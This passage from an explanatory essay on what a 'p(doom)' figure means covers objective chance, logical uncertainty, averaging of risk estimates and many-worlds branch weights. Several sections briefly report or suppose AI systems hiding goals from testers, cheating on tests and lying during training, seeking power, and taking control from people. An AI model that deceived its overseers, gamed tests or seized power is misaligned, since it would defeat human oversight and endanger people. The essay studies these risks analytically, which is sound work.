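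If you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should be 50% confident that it will. Lewis also considers a coin with a displaced centre of mass that has landed heads 86 times in 100, and whose duplicates have landed heads about 90% of the time in thousands of tosses. If you somehow remain certain that its chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, you should still be 50% confident of heads. The earlier tosses are evidence about the chance, and they shouldn't change your confidence once you know the chance.

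The formula needs a qualification, as Schwarz explains in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*. If your evidence includes the fact that the coin landed tails, your credence in heads has to be 0, whatever the chance was. Lewis therefore applied the Principle only to people whose other evidence is admissible, meaning roughly that it bears on the outcome only through the chance. He treated facts about the past, and about how chances depend on it, as admissible. A reliable message from 2050 saying that humanity had survived would be inadmissible.

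By the same Principle, a person who is unsure of a chance should set her credence to the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each seems to her. Suppose she thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is either 2% or 40%, and finds these equally likely. Her credence should be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%, even though she is certain that the chance isn't 21%. If there is a true p(doom), Soares and Hubinger could both be reporting such averages, and the true value might be far from either figure.

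### Chances as part of the best summary of history

Lewis's own account of chance doesn't appeal to hidden tendencies. In the version that *Chance Debugged* (Dohrn 2021) sets out, the world is a vast mosaic of particular facts, each with its place in space and time, and the chances depend entirely on these facts. A theory summarises the mosaic well if it is simple, tells us a lot (strength) and makes what actually happened probable (fit). Chances are the probabilities in the theory that best balances these three virtues. Jenann Ismael's *How to be Humean* stresses that laws and chances come as a package, so we can't match them one by one with patterns in the world.

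For example, if people tossed coins only 100 times in all of history and got 52 heads, a list of the results would be complete but long. A theory that gives every toss a 0.52 chance of heads is short, and it makes the actual record about 8% more probable than a theory with 0.5 does. The 0.5 theory is simpler still and would probably be the best overall. So Lewis's account, unlike finite frequentism, doesn't automatically treat the observed frequency as the true probability.

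It also partly explains why chances should guide belief. In *From Chance to Credence*, Schwarz reasons that if the best theory gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, and a good theory fits the world, then about half of all tosses land heads, so 0.5 is a sensible credence for the next one. He notes that this works only for events with many duplicates, to which any acceptable theory gives the same probability. *Beyond the Magical Thinking Behind the Principal Principle* (2015) goes further, arguing that none of the main theories of chance has justified the step from a general probability to a single case.

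Suppose that history contains exactly one attempt to build superintelligence. A theory that includes "the chance of AI catastrophe was 10%" would be no simpler than one that correctly states whether a catastrophe happened, and the plain statement is stronger and fits better. The best summary of history would therefore seem to state the outcome or leave it out, with no chance in either case. More attempts would add little reason to include a chance, because a permanent loss of human control would probably end the series, leaving at most one catastrophe in the record.

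A unique event can still have a chance. A well-shuffled pack of 52 cards is almost certainly in an order that no pack has been in before, yet that order had a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, because the best summary covers shuffles in general. An asteroid strike that ended civilisation would likewise have a chance based on the general pattern of impacts. A unique social event could have one too, if its chance followed from more general probabilities, either in physics or in some science of how companies, states and technologies behave. Social scientists have few numerical regularities of that sort, and none extends to machines taking control from people.

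Lewis's summary also covers the whole of history, including the future. Dohrn notes that someone who knew all of history could therefore know the chances with certainty. Past tosses give us enough evidence about a coin's chances, but nearly all the relevant facts about superintelligence lie in the future, so even with a perfect record of the past we might not know whether catastrophe has an objective chance today.

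### Chance in a deterministic world

If the world is deterministic, its complete present state and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that the only chances in a deterministic world are 0 and 1. He holds that chance must be connected in certain ways to other things, including credence, possibility, time and causation, and that no number between 0 and 1 could have all these connections in such a world.

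The link between chance and credence gives a simple version of the argument. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature imply how a coin will land, so someone who knew them all would be certain of heads if the coin was going to land heads. These facts are admissible evidence, so if the chance of heads were 50%, the Principal Principle would require that person to be only 50% confident. The chance therefore can't be 50%. An event with some chance of happening should also be possible given the past and the laws, but determinism allows only one future, which again rules out a 50% chance. If Schaffer is right and the world is deterministic, the true p(doom) is already 0% or 100%, and a figure in between can only reflect our ignorance.

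Many philosophers think that this proves too much. Classical statistical mechanics, the theory of how heat and gases behave, uses probabilities between 0 and 1 even though its underlying laws are deterministic. Eagle thinks anyone who denies that these probabilities are real has a heavy burden to explain why, since they predict so well. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, argues that sciences other than fundamental physics would have probabilistic laws even in a deterministic world, and that the probabilities in those laws meet every requirement for being chances. One such law in genetics is that a parent passes on each of its two copies of a gene with probability 1/2.

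Glynn resolves the conflict with determinism by making chances relative to a level of description. If we specify the position and speed of every particle, a coin's chance of heads is 0 or 1. If we specify only that someone tosses it in the normal way, many arrangements of particles match the description, about half of them lead to heads, and the chance is 50%. Christian List and Marcus Pivato also defend chances at higher levels of description. Emery argues in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation* that people who deny such chances take on substantial metaphysical commitments that our best science doesn't require.

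Glynn seems right about coins and genes, but his argument doesn't extend easily to AI catastrophe. The chances he describes come from probabilistic laws, and no science has a probabilistic law of AI takeovers. If chances depend on the level of description, p(doom) might also have several true values. Given only that several companies are racing to build superintelligence, the chance might be 30%. Given the inner workings of the leading company's model as well, it might be 2% or 90%. Someone who asks for the true figure would have to say which facts to take as given.

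Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic. In some versions of quantum mechanics, the basic laws include chances. Others, such as the many-worlds interpretation, are deterministic, and defenders of many-worlds use branch weights where other physicists speak of chances. Even if the laws include chances, the chance of AI catastrophe could be very close to 0 or 1, since random particle events may make little difference to what governments and companies do, at least in the short run.

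### Chances at different dates

Lewis's first version of the Principle, which *Lewis on chance* reproduces, refers to the chance of an event at a time t. Chances change as events rule out some futures. Growiec and Prettner's formula shows how much they can change, if we treat all four of its probabilities as chances of 0.5 and suppose that an AI's goals don't affect how likely it is to take over.

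| Stage reached | Chance of doom if its goals turn out bad | Chance of doom if its goals turn out good |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 19% | 19% |
| Transformative AI exists, but its goals are still open | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| The AI has its goals | 50% | 25% |
| The AI has taken over | 100% | 50% |

The chance of catastrophe changes whether or not anyone notices. It drops to 0 if transformative AI doesn't arrive in the chosen period. When an AI's goals settle during training, the chance moves to 50% or 25%, but developers who can't see the goals should keep their estimate at 37.5%.

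A statement of the chance of AI catastrophe must therefore include the date on which the chance holds, as well as a deadline for the event. Christiano's 10–20% from early 2023 and Hubinger's figure from September 2026 could differ and both be correct about the chance, even if they had meant the same event. The chance also depends on what governments and companies decide, so a new treaty could change it suddenly.

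### Whether anyone could know the chance

For AI catastrophe to have a chance strictly between 0 and 1 today, the outcome has to be open in some sense, and something in the world has to determine how likely each possibility is. The laws of physics could do this if they are probabilistic and if random particle events can end up affecting who builds superintelligence or how carefully they build it. Otherwise, there would have to be real chances at the level of companies, governments and machines. People who accept single-case propensities can say that the present state of the world has the required tendency without any law or pattern behind it, but they still face Eagle's objections.

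Even if AI catastrophe has a true probability, we don't have a way to find it. Calculating it from physics would require the state of every relevant particle and far more computation than anyone has, and we don't know any higher-level laws that would give it. Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence, because survival is just 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable if the chance of catastrophe is 10% as if it is 50%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, since it is five times as probable if the chance is 50% as if it is 10%, but there might be nobody left to use that evidence.

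Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by asking how high a p(doom) a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. To apply this limit, a government would need a figure for the actual risk to compare with it. Since nobody knows the chance, if there is one, that figure would have to come from somebody's judgement.

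## Uncertainty about facts that are already settled

Some of anyone's uncertainty about AI catastrophe is about the future, such as which company will build superintelligence first or whether governments will agree on a treaty. Some is about things that are already true or false. A card dealt face down already is or isn't the ace of spades, and a player who gives this a probability of 1 in 52 is only describing their own ignorance. Similarly, the newest model in a laboratory either has a goal that it hides from its testers or doesn't. A particular training method, applied to a system much smarter than people, either tends to produce hidden goals or doesn't, and no treaty or election will change that.

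Even people who believe in objective chances usually give a settled fact a chance of 0 or 1, so any probability in between has to be somebody's credence.

### How hard alignment might be

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible" and divides this range into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the techniques of 2023, including training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, and so must not build it. It adds that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

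Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, later drew the range as a graph, with levels of difficulty named after the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger uses the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. If all that remains is to train away misbehaviour that people can easily detect, alignment is a steam-engine problem, and he expects researchers to solve it. But he thinks it could be an Apollo problem, because most of the reasons to expect difficulty haven't come up yet. People can still read what a model did and judge it, which won't work once models do things that people can't understand. Companies also haven't done much training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which reward a system for gathering resources and power.

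His colleague Jan Leike is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo, because models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on tests and lying. He admits that the memo did not age well. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI try to provoke a model into misbehaving while another judges the result, and on this test its models improved a lot within six months. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated some failures. Leike agrees with Hubinger that researchers are still working "on easy mode". But he thinks people don't have to align superintelligence themselves if they can build a trustworthy AI that matches them at alignment research and let it do the work.

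*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had expected, but the lower end of his range for existential risk from AI is still 5%. These people largely agree about today's models but differ over how much can be inferred from them about later ones.

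### Credences in things that could be worked out

In principle, someone could calculate some of the answers. A training run is a computation, and the finished model follows from the program, the data and the random numbers as surely as the digits of pi follow from pi's definition. Nobody can do that calculation for a system that doesn't exist yet, and researchers can't yet reliably determine a finished model's goals by examining it. But these limits come from a lack of computing power and understanding, rather than from any remaining chance in the outcome.

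Philosophers call uncertainty about what logic already settles logical uncertainty, and it conflicts with the usual axioms of probability. Those axioms give probability 1 to whatever logic guarantees, so a perfectly rational person should already be certain of every digit of pi. Yet a sensible person would put the probability that the digit in place 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7 at 10%. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that a realistic theory should hold people only to the consequences they have actually worked out. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of "evolving" or "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thinking alone. For example, a chess player can become more confident that a position is winning after an hour's analysis, although the rules already determine whether it is.

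In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long computations. Their shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains the algorithm by comparing it to a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and a price of 50 cents means a credence of 50%. Very roughly, the prices are good if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

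Digits of pi show how this constrains a credence. Suppose the reasoner prices shares in "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for every digit. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who sells the shares pays out 10 cents on average and keeps the other 10. The trader's profits grow without limit as computers work out more digits, unless the price falls to around 10 cents.

Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so the price of a share that paid out only on a proof would reflect the probability that the statement is provable rather than the probability that it is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes how logical induction avoids this. It values a trader's shares under every way of assigning true or false to the statements that is consistent with what a theorem-proving program has established so far. If the program has shown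 that P and Q can't both be true, one share of each is together worth at most $1. A share of P and a share of not-P are together worth exactly $1 even if nobody ever settles P, so their prices add up to $1, as probabilities should add up to 1.

So a credence in a settled fact can do more than express ignorance, because some credences are better than others even before anyone knows the answer. But logical induction's guarantees concern the long run, and in the pi example the reasoner learns from a long series of digits that somebody eventually calculates. Researchers can train many small models and see which develop hidden goals, but they have no such series for superintelligence, and logical induction doesn't supply a probability for that case.

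### A risk that holds in none of the cases

A person who is unsure how hard alignment is can still give one probability of catastrophe. Suppose she considers three cases (the numbers are invented).

| How hard alignment is | Her credence | Risk of catastrophe if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 2% | 1.2 points |
| Hard | 0.3 | 40% | 12 points |
| Nearly impossible | 0.1 | 95% | 9.5 points |
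| Total | 1 | | 22.7 points |

The rule that she uses is the law of total probability. It tells her to multiply the risk in each case by her credence in that case and add the results:

P(catastrophe) = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.227.

Her p(doom) is about 23%, but if she found out how hard alignment is, she would change it to 2%, 40% or 95%. The calculation is like averaging over possible chances under the Principal Principle, and it is equally valid if the figures in the third column are credences rather than chances.

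The split shows where her risk comes from, which the total does not. She thinks alignment is probably easy, but the easy case contributes only about a twentieth of the risk. Removing all the risk in that case would lower her total by 1.2 points, whereas halving the risk in the hard case would lower it by 6. Anthropic similarly said in 2023 that its safety research was most likely to make a large difference in the intermediate scenarios.

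The split also helps explain how Leike and Hubinger can look at the same models and worry to different degrees. Suppose today's models pass their audits. If passing is 90% likely when alignment is easy and only 10% likely when it isn't, then passing is strong evidence that alignment is easy, and her 23% should fall to about 6%. If passing is instead 60% likely when alignment isn't easy, because the hard problems appear only in smarter systems, her 23% falls only to 18%. Most of the argument about good behaviour in current models is about how likely they would be to pass if alignment weren't easy. Anthropic's warning that pessimistic scenarios may look optimistic until late implies that this probability is high.

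### Shared and independent risks

Two people can both give a 20% risk to building a superintelligence and disagree about the risk if humanity does it ten times. One thinks each attempt carries its own separate risk, like a roll of a five-sided die. The probability that all ten go well is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance of at least one disaster. The other thinks there is a 20% chance that the training method doesn't work, in which case the first attempt already fails, and that otherwise all ten go well. The probability of at least one disaster is then 20% whether humanity makes one attempt, ten or a thousand.

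The person with the three cases in the table falls between them. If the attempts are independent once the difficulty is fixed, the risk of at least one disaster in ten attempts is 18% in the easy case and over 99% in the other two. Her overall credence in at least one disaster is therefore about 51%. Treating her 23% as an independent risk on each attempt would give 92%.

The more of the risk the attempts share, the more a success should lower the estimated risk of the next one. Someone who thinks the risks are independent would not change her estimate for the tenth attempt after nine successes, while someone who thinks the method either always works or always fails would be certain after one. The person in the table would lower her estimate of the risk for the next attempt from 23% to about 11% after a first success. This assumes that the attempts are alike, and the worry about superintelligence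 is that a method that works on today's models might fail on much smarter ones.

When outcomes depend on the same unknown fact, repeated attempts carry less total risk than if the outcomes were independent, but safeguards are more likely to fail together. If a laboratory has ten independent safeguards that each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. A reader who commented on Leike's essay raised this problem for his plan to hand alignment research to AI. The reader argued that human science is reliable largely because independent groups make different mistakes and catch each other's. Copies of one model, or closely related models, might all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent group to notice it.

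The total risk from a single attempt also depends on how the individual risks overlap. Early in 2024, Hubinger listed three ways in which training could make a model misaligned and gave each a probability of being a catastrophic problem. He gave 5–10% to learning to predict text, the first stage of training, and has since lowered this to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to later training that accidentally favours a misaligned character, and 20–25% to training on long tasks that reward seeking power. If the three problems are independent, the probability that at least one is catastrophic is 32–43% on the 2024 figures. If the two less likely problems would arise only when the most likely one does, it is 20–25%.

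### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. Its central estimate was a 15% risk of catastrophe if someone builds AGI, and it treated a drop below 7% as a large change. Alex Bates entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which put the risk from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%.

Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps. For example, people must have strong incentives to build AGI, and an AGI that seeks power must succeed in disempowering humanity. He asked 42 readers of online forums for the probability of each step, given the ones before. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. When he asked the same people directly for the overall risk, their average answer was 23.2%.

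Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no aliens. He picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each result represented a world we might live in. Because a single very low answer makes the whole product low and no high answer can make up for it, just over half of the worlds had a risk below 3%. To summarise the worlds, he took the geometric mean of their odds, multiplying all 5,000 odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary arithmetic mean of the 5,000 risks was 9.65%.

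Critics replied that only the arithmetic mean was correct for this purpose. If the simulated worlds are the possibilities and each is equally likely, then by the law of total probability the overall risk is the sum of the worlds' risks, each weighted by 1/5,000, which is the arithmetic mean. One reader pointed out that the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the worlds. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, so the total can't be 1.6%.

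The geometric mean comes out too low because it gives great weight to differences between tiny risks. A world with a risk of one in a million and a world with a risk of one in a thousand both add almost nothing to the probability of catastrophe, but the first pulls the geometric mean down much further. For the three cases in the table above, the geometric mean of the odds would give about 10% instead of 23%. The same error appears if you toss a fair coin to choose between an urn with 1% red balls and an urn with 49%, draw a ball, and repeat the whole procedure many times. About a quarter of the balls will be red, which matches the arithmetic mean, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%.

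Bates answered that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and that any single average hides what matters. His essay compares using an average risk to making trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the human average. An average number of legs or alien civilisations can describe a case that never occurs, but the comparison fails for a yes-or-no event, because the event's probability is the average over the possible worlds. Anyone deciding whether to pay for protection against a single catastrophe needs that probability.

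He was right that some decisions need more. He described a house with a 10% risk of fire each year, whose owner learns that the annual risk is 50% for houses wired by a bad electrician named Smith and 1% for the rest. These figures are consistent if the owner is about 18% confident that Smith did the wiring. Over five years, a true 10% annual risk would mean a 41% chance of at least one fire, while the mixture gives only 22%. The owner's best move is to find out who did the wiring. Bates drew the same lesson for AI, that funders should spend much more on discovering whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

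Bates's simulation has a second weakness. It draws each step from a different respondent, which wrongly treats the steps as independent. Suppose a sceptic gives 10% to each of the six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and about 94%, so someone who thinks each is equally likely to be right should say 47%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of only 2.6%, because in many of the simulated worlds the pessimist is right about some steps and the sceptic about others. But if alignment is hard in general, several steps probably become more likely together. Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The arithmetic mean rose to 17.3%, slightly above the foundation's original estimate. The geometric mean of the odds rose only to 2.3%, so his choice of average had lowered the headline figure more than the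 mixing had.

The survey also can't separate uncertainty about settled facts from uncertainty about the future. A respondent who thinks survival depends on something as open as a coin toss in 2040 would answer 50%. So would a respondent who is equally torn between a world where alignment is so easy that the risk is 1% and one where it is so hard that the risk is 99%. Only the second has a reason to fund research into which world we live in. Because each respondent gave a single number for each step, the spread in Bates's results comes from disagreement between respondents and doesn't include the second respondent's uncertainty.

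## Many worlds and the "fraction of worlds" in which humanity survives

People who discuss AI risk often state their credences in terms of worlds. Someone with a p(doom) of 80% may say that humanity survives "in 20% of worlds", and LessWrong users often compare worlds where alignment is easy with worlds where it is hard. "20% of worlds" sounds like a share of counted cases, which is what a frequentist requires, but whether there are any cases to count depends on what "world" means.

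Most speakers use "world" to mean a way things might be, for all they know. The three cases in the earlier table on the difficulty of alignment are worlds in this sense, and the share given to each is only a credence. "Humanity survives in 20% of worlds" then just means "I am 20% confident that humanity survives".

Philosophers use "possible world" differently, to mean a complete way that everything could have been. The digit of pi in place 10¹⁰⁰ is the same in every possible world, whatever probability someone who hasn't calculated it gives to its being a 7. There are infinitely many possible worlds, and there is no agreed or privileged way to measure the fraction in which humanity survives.

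A quantum branch, the third kind of world, is a piece of physical reality if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. Branches have shares, which physics fixes regardless of anyone's opinion, so a reader could easily take "20% of worlds" as a statement about branches.

### Branches and their weights

Physicists describe an atom by its quantum state, which can combine several alternatives, such as the atom being in the left half of a box and the atom being in the right half. Each alternative has a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of finding an alternative when you measure is the square of the size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are 0.6 for left and 0.8 for right, a detector finds the atom on the left with probability 0.36 and on the right with probability 0.64.

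An isolated quantum state evolves deterministically. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, considers what happens if detectors and people obey the same law. The detector ends up in a combination of reading "left" and reading "right". Anyone who looks at it also ends up in a combination, of a person who has seen only "left" and a person who has seen only "right". Contact with the air and other surroundings soon spreads the difference, and the two parts stop affecting each other. Physicists call this process decoherence. Each part then looks like an ordinary world.

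On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, both parts are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) notes that accepting these parallel worlds removes fundamental randomness from physics. Wallace thinks many-worlds is the only consistent reading of quantum mechanics as physicists now use it, though he admits this is controversial.

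The weight of a branch is the square of the size of its amplitude, so the left branch has weight 0.36 and the right branch 0.64. Weight has nothing to do with the number of branches. Wallace explains that there isn't even an approximate number of branches, since a description on one scale may give 100 and a finer one 10,000. If "20% of branches" means anything, it has to mean branches that together hold 20% of the weight.

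### Why weight might count as probability

If every result happens in some branch, it isn't obvious why anyone should treat branch weights as probabilities. In 1999, the physicist David Deutsch argued for doing so based on what a rational person would choose. Wallace (2009) turned his argument into a theorem in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. The main idea has two steps.

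Suppose a device will show plus or minus with equal weight, and you can bet on either result to win a prize. After the payout, someone erases every trace of the reading and leaves only the prize. Both bets then produce the same physical state, with a prize in half the weight and none in the other half. If you care only about the prize, you won't mind the erasure, so you have no reason to prefer one bet to the other. Results with equal weight should therefore matter to you equally.

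Next, suppose you win with weight 2/3 and get nothing with weight 1/3. A further measurement with two equally weighted results splits the winning branch into two branches of weight 1/3 without changing the prize. There are now three branches of equal weight, and you win in two of them. You should therefore value the original bet exactly as you value a bet that wins in two of three equally weighted branches. Wallace extends this reasoning to prove that a rational person ranks actions by their average benefit, with each branch counting in proportion to its weight.

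The second step assumes that you don't care about extra branching as such. Someone who counted branches would say that the further measurement had turned one winner into two. Wallace answers that branching happens all the time and that there is no definite number of branches, so nobody could follow a rule that relied on counting them.

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, ask why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. The usual answer is that rational people are more likely to succeed, but that answer relies on probability, which Wallace was trying to explain. Some branches contain people who break all of Wallace's rules and do well anyway, and we can't dismiss those branches as improbable unless we already take low weight to mean low probability. Adlam and Barandes compare the branches to a jar in which 43 of 100 marbles are red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%,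 but it isn't a probability of anything until someone draws a marble, and many worlds has no step in which a branch is drawn.

Wallace pointed out in 2009 that other theories do no better, because they simply postulate Lewis's Principal Principle, that credences should follow chances. Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, likewise postulates that weights in many-worlds are the probabilities of what an observer's future selves will find recorded. He compares this to dealing four aces to four players. Someone is certain to receive the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1/4 chance of it. He concedes that the players are separate people before the deal, whereas all the later observers continue one person. With this postulate, many-worlds does no worse than its rivals, but it gives up Deutsch's hope of deriving probability from something else. Adlam and Barandes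 also reject the postulate, because they think branches aren't basic enough in the theory to appear in its axioms.

For p(doom), the outcome of this dispute matters less than the theorem's restriction to people who know the weights. As *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) notes, Wallace himself stresses that the theorem gives no guidance when the quantum state is unknown. He also contrasts a neutron's 50% chance of decaying in the next 608 seconds with a candidate's 30% chance of winning an election, which may express only a personal belief. A p(doom) is much more like the election forecast.

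### A 20% credence and 20% of the branches

One LessWrong user has asked others to stop treating possible futures and quantum branches as the same thing. The user gives the example of a computer program with a bug. Before the program runs, you may be unsure whether its answer will be right, but the bug is already there and will produce the same wrong answer in every later branch. The difficulty of alignment may also be already fixed, so that if alignment is too hard for us, it is too hard in all of our future branches.

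Two people can therefore both be 20% confident of survival and expect quite different things of the branches.

| What the person thinks | Share of branch weight in which humanity survives |
|---|---|
| Survival depends on a quantum event with weight 0.2 | 20%, for certain |
| Survival depends only on whether alignment is easy, which is 20% likely | 100% if it is easy, 0% if it is hard |

In both cases the credence is an average over the shares the person considers possible, as it was for unknown chances under the Principal Principle. But the second person is certain that the share isn't 20%. The LessWrong user described the second kind of hope. It came from the user's limited ability to predict a complicated situation, and it would be just as strong if reality never branched.

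Another participant agreed that ignorance matters more than quantum luck here, but thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least some future branches contain survivors. The first user accepted that "every branch is doomed" had been a poor example. The main point still holds, because the branches with survivors could have only a billionth of a billionth of the total weight.

Whether a fact is the same in every branch can also depend on when the branches separated, so a share of branches, like a chance, needs a starting date. Wallace thinks that almost all our beliefs outside fundamental physics are really about where we are in the branching. If a laboratory's newest model has a hidden goal, it has that goal in every branch that begins now. But small accidents during training may have gone differently in a branch that split off last year, so the model there could lack the goal. The training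 method's tendency to produce hidden goals in systems of that sort is the same in all these branches.

### How much is still open

Quantum accidents have less time to change the outcome when the starting date is closer to the catastrophe. In a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, an alignment researcher argued that if humanity is far from solving alignment, the branches in which the same people survive probably hold less than 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight. That is the weight of the branch in which 75 fair quantum coins all land heads, about one part in 4 × 10²². The researcher used the number in a side argument about whether luckier branches could rescue doomed ones, and did not offer it as an estimate.

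Critics thought the next few years were more chaotic than that. For example, a war over Taiwan might stop the production of advanced chips. They also argued that if one researcher's career lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 10 billion, even minor luck matters. Quantum accidents over ten years could easily decide whether that researcher loses a week to illness, which is about a thousandth of a 20-year career. Such luck would therefore change the risk by about one in 10 trillion, nearly four billion times 2⁻⁷⁵. The critics said that anyone who thinks luck matters far less than this should think the same of their own work, and might do more good by buying malaria nets.

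The researcher replied that the outcome is probably fixed, but that we don't know which way, and that not knowing is reason enough to keep working. They also agreed that luck matters much more over decades, since quantum accidents affect which people are born.

In the critics' calculation, the figure of one in 10 billion is an average over everything the researcher is unsure about, and one critic admitted that this made the argument messy. All of the benefit could come from a small credence that events are finely balanced. The critics showed that luck has to matter in some of the cases the researcher takes seriously, but not that it matters in the cases the researcher was describing, where humanity is far off course.

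### A digit of pi and seven coins

Miller and Turchin devised an example that combines both kinds of uncertainty. Before going to sleep, a woman guesses the tenth digit of pi, which she doesn't know. While she sleeps, a machine tosses seven quantum coins. It kills her unless her guess was right or all seven coins land heads.

Her guess has a 1 in 10 probability of being right, and seven heads have a probability of 1 in 128. Her probability of waking is therefore 1 − (9/10 × 127/128), or about 10.7%. If she does wake, Bayes' theorem gives

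P(right guess, given that she wakes) = 0.1 / 0.107 ≈ 93%.

The branches look quite different depending on the digit.

| Her guess | Her credence | Share of branch weight in which she wakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% against, 10% for | 100% |
| Wrong | 10% against, 90% for | 1/128, or about 0.8% |

She is 10.7% confident that she will wake, but whatever the digit is, the fraction of branches in which she wakes is not 10.7%. This is because the digit is the same in every branch and only the coin results differ.

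Miller and Turchin apply the example to someone who expects AI to kill everyone. This person assigns a 10% chance to being wrong about the danger and a 1 in 128 chance to humanity being saved by extreme luck. If humanity survives, the person should be about 93% confident that they were wrong.

Miller and Turchin are mainly interested in people who believe in quantum immortality, the idea that you are certain to find yourself alive because some branch always contains a survivor. A sleeper who believes this is sure that she will wake. She also knows that on waking she should be 93% confident of her guess, so it seems she should already be 93% confident before going to bed, although going to bed tells her nothing about pi. A rival argument concludes that the coins will probably save her, because her guess is 90% likely to be wrong, and if it is wrong the coins are certain to save her. Miller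 and Turchin consider giving up on such probabilities, accepting the strange knowledge of pi, or supposing that events that help a person survive become more likely in advance. In a journal article, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that combining quantum immortality with a high p(doom) requires rejecting simple Bayesian reasoning or going beyond it.

The puzzle disappears if we treat weights as probabilities. A sleeper with a wrong guess then has a 1 in 128 chance of waking instead of being certain to wake, and the 93% applies only if she wakes. A reply in the forum thread *looking for answers about quantum immortality* similarly says that survivors in the very distant future may exist, but only in extremely "thin" branches. Believers in quantum immortality have to explain why it doesn't matter that these branches are thin.

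### Splitting the timeline

A writer on another forum proposed using quantum randomness to protect humanity. A quantum device would decide a policy question, such as whether a large funder should invest in a particular AI company, so that different branches follow different policies. If one policy proved fatal, the branches with the other might survive.

Suppose each of two policies has a 50% probability of saving humanity, and separate unknown facts determine whether each one works. Suppose also that an ordinary decision would select the same policy in every branch.

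| | Ordinary decision | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives in all branches | 50% | 25% |
| Humanity survives in half the weight | 0% | 50% |
| Humanity survives in no branch | 50% | 25% |
| Average surviving share | 50% | 50% |

The coin raises both the probability that at least one branch survives and the probability that at least one is lost from 50% to 75%. The average share of branches that survive stays at 50%, and anyone living through the experiment still has a 50% credence in survival.

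Even this change in the spread occurs only if the policies could lead to different outcomes. Choosing the colour of a house with a quantum coin would split the branches without improving either one's chance of surviving AI. Splitting also achieves nothing if alignment is impossible under both policies, and if the outcome already depends heavily on quantum luck, the branches will differ anyway. One critic thought that some branches will survive without deliberate splitting because there are so many. The proposer replied that survival in those branches might require very unlikely events, such as the first few people to work out how to build AGI all dying of aneurysms until governments took notice.

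More generally, if the device gives weight *q* to policy A and the rest to policy B, the average surviving share is

*q* × P(survival under A) + (1 − *q*) × P(survival under B).

Choosing between two policies with a quantum coin can never give a higher probability of success than choosing the better policy. If policy A has a 60% probability of success and policy B has 40%, an even quantum coin gives 50%, 10 percentage points lower than choosing A.

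Someone might still accept a lower average to make it more likely that humanity survives somewhere, as a parent might care especially that at least one child survives a shipwreck. This preference about how survival is spread over branches has to give some weight to the matching certainty that humanity doesn't survive in others. It also can't be based on counting branches. If each branch counted equally, a person could double the value of the world by measuring particles, without changing anybody's life.

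## The degree-of-belief view and bets on extinction

On the frequency view, AI catastrophe has no probability, and if catastrophe has an objective chance, nobody knows how to find it. In practice, then, a p(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief. The degree-of-belief view holds that all probabilities are credences, but it still needs an account of what the number measures, because people can feel worried about AI without the feeling being precise enough to distinguish 10% from 15%.

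The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed that a person's credence in a claim is the odds at which they would bet on it.

### Belief as a willingness to bet

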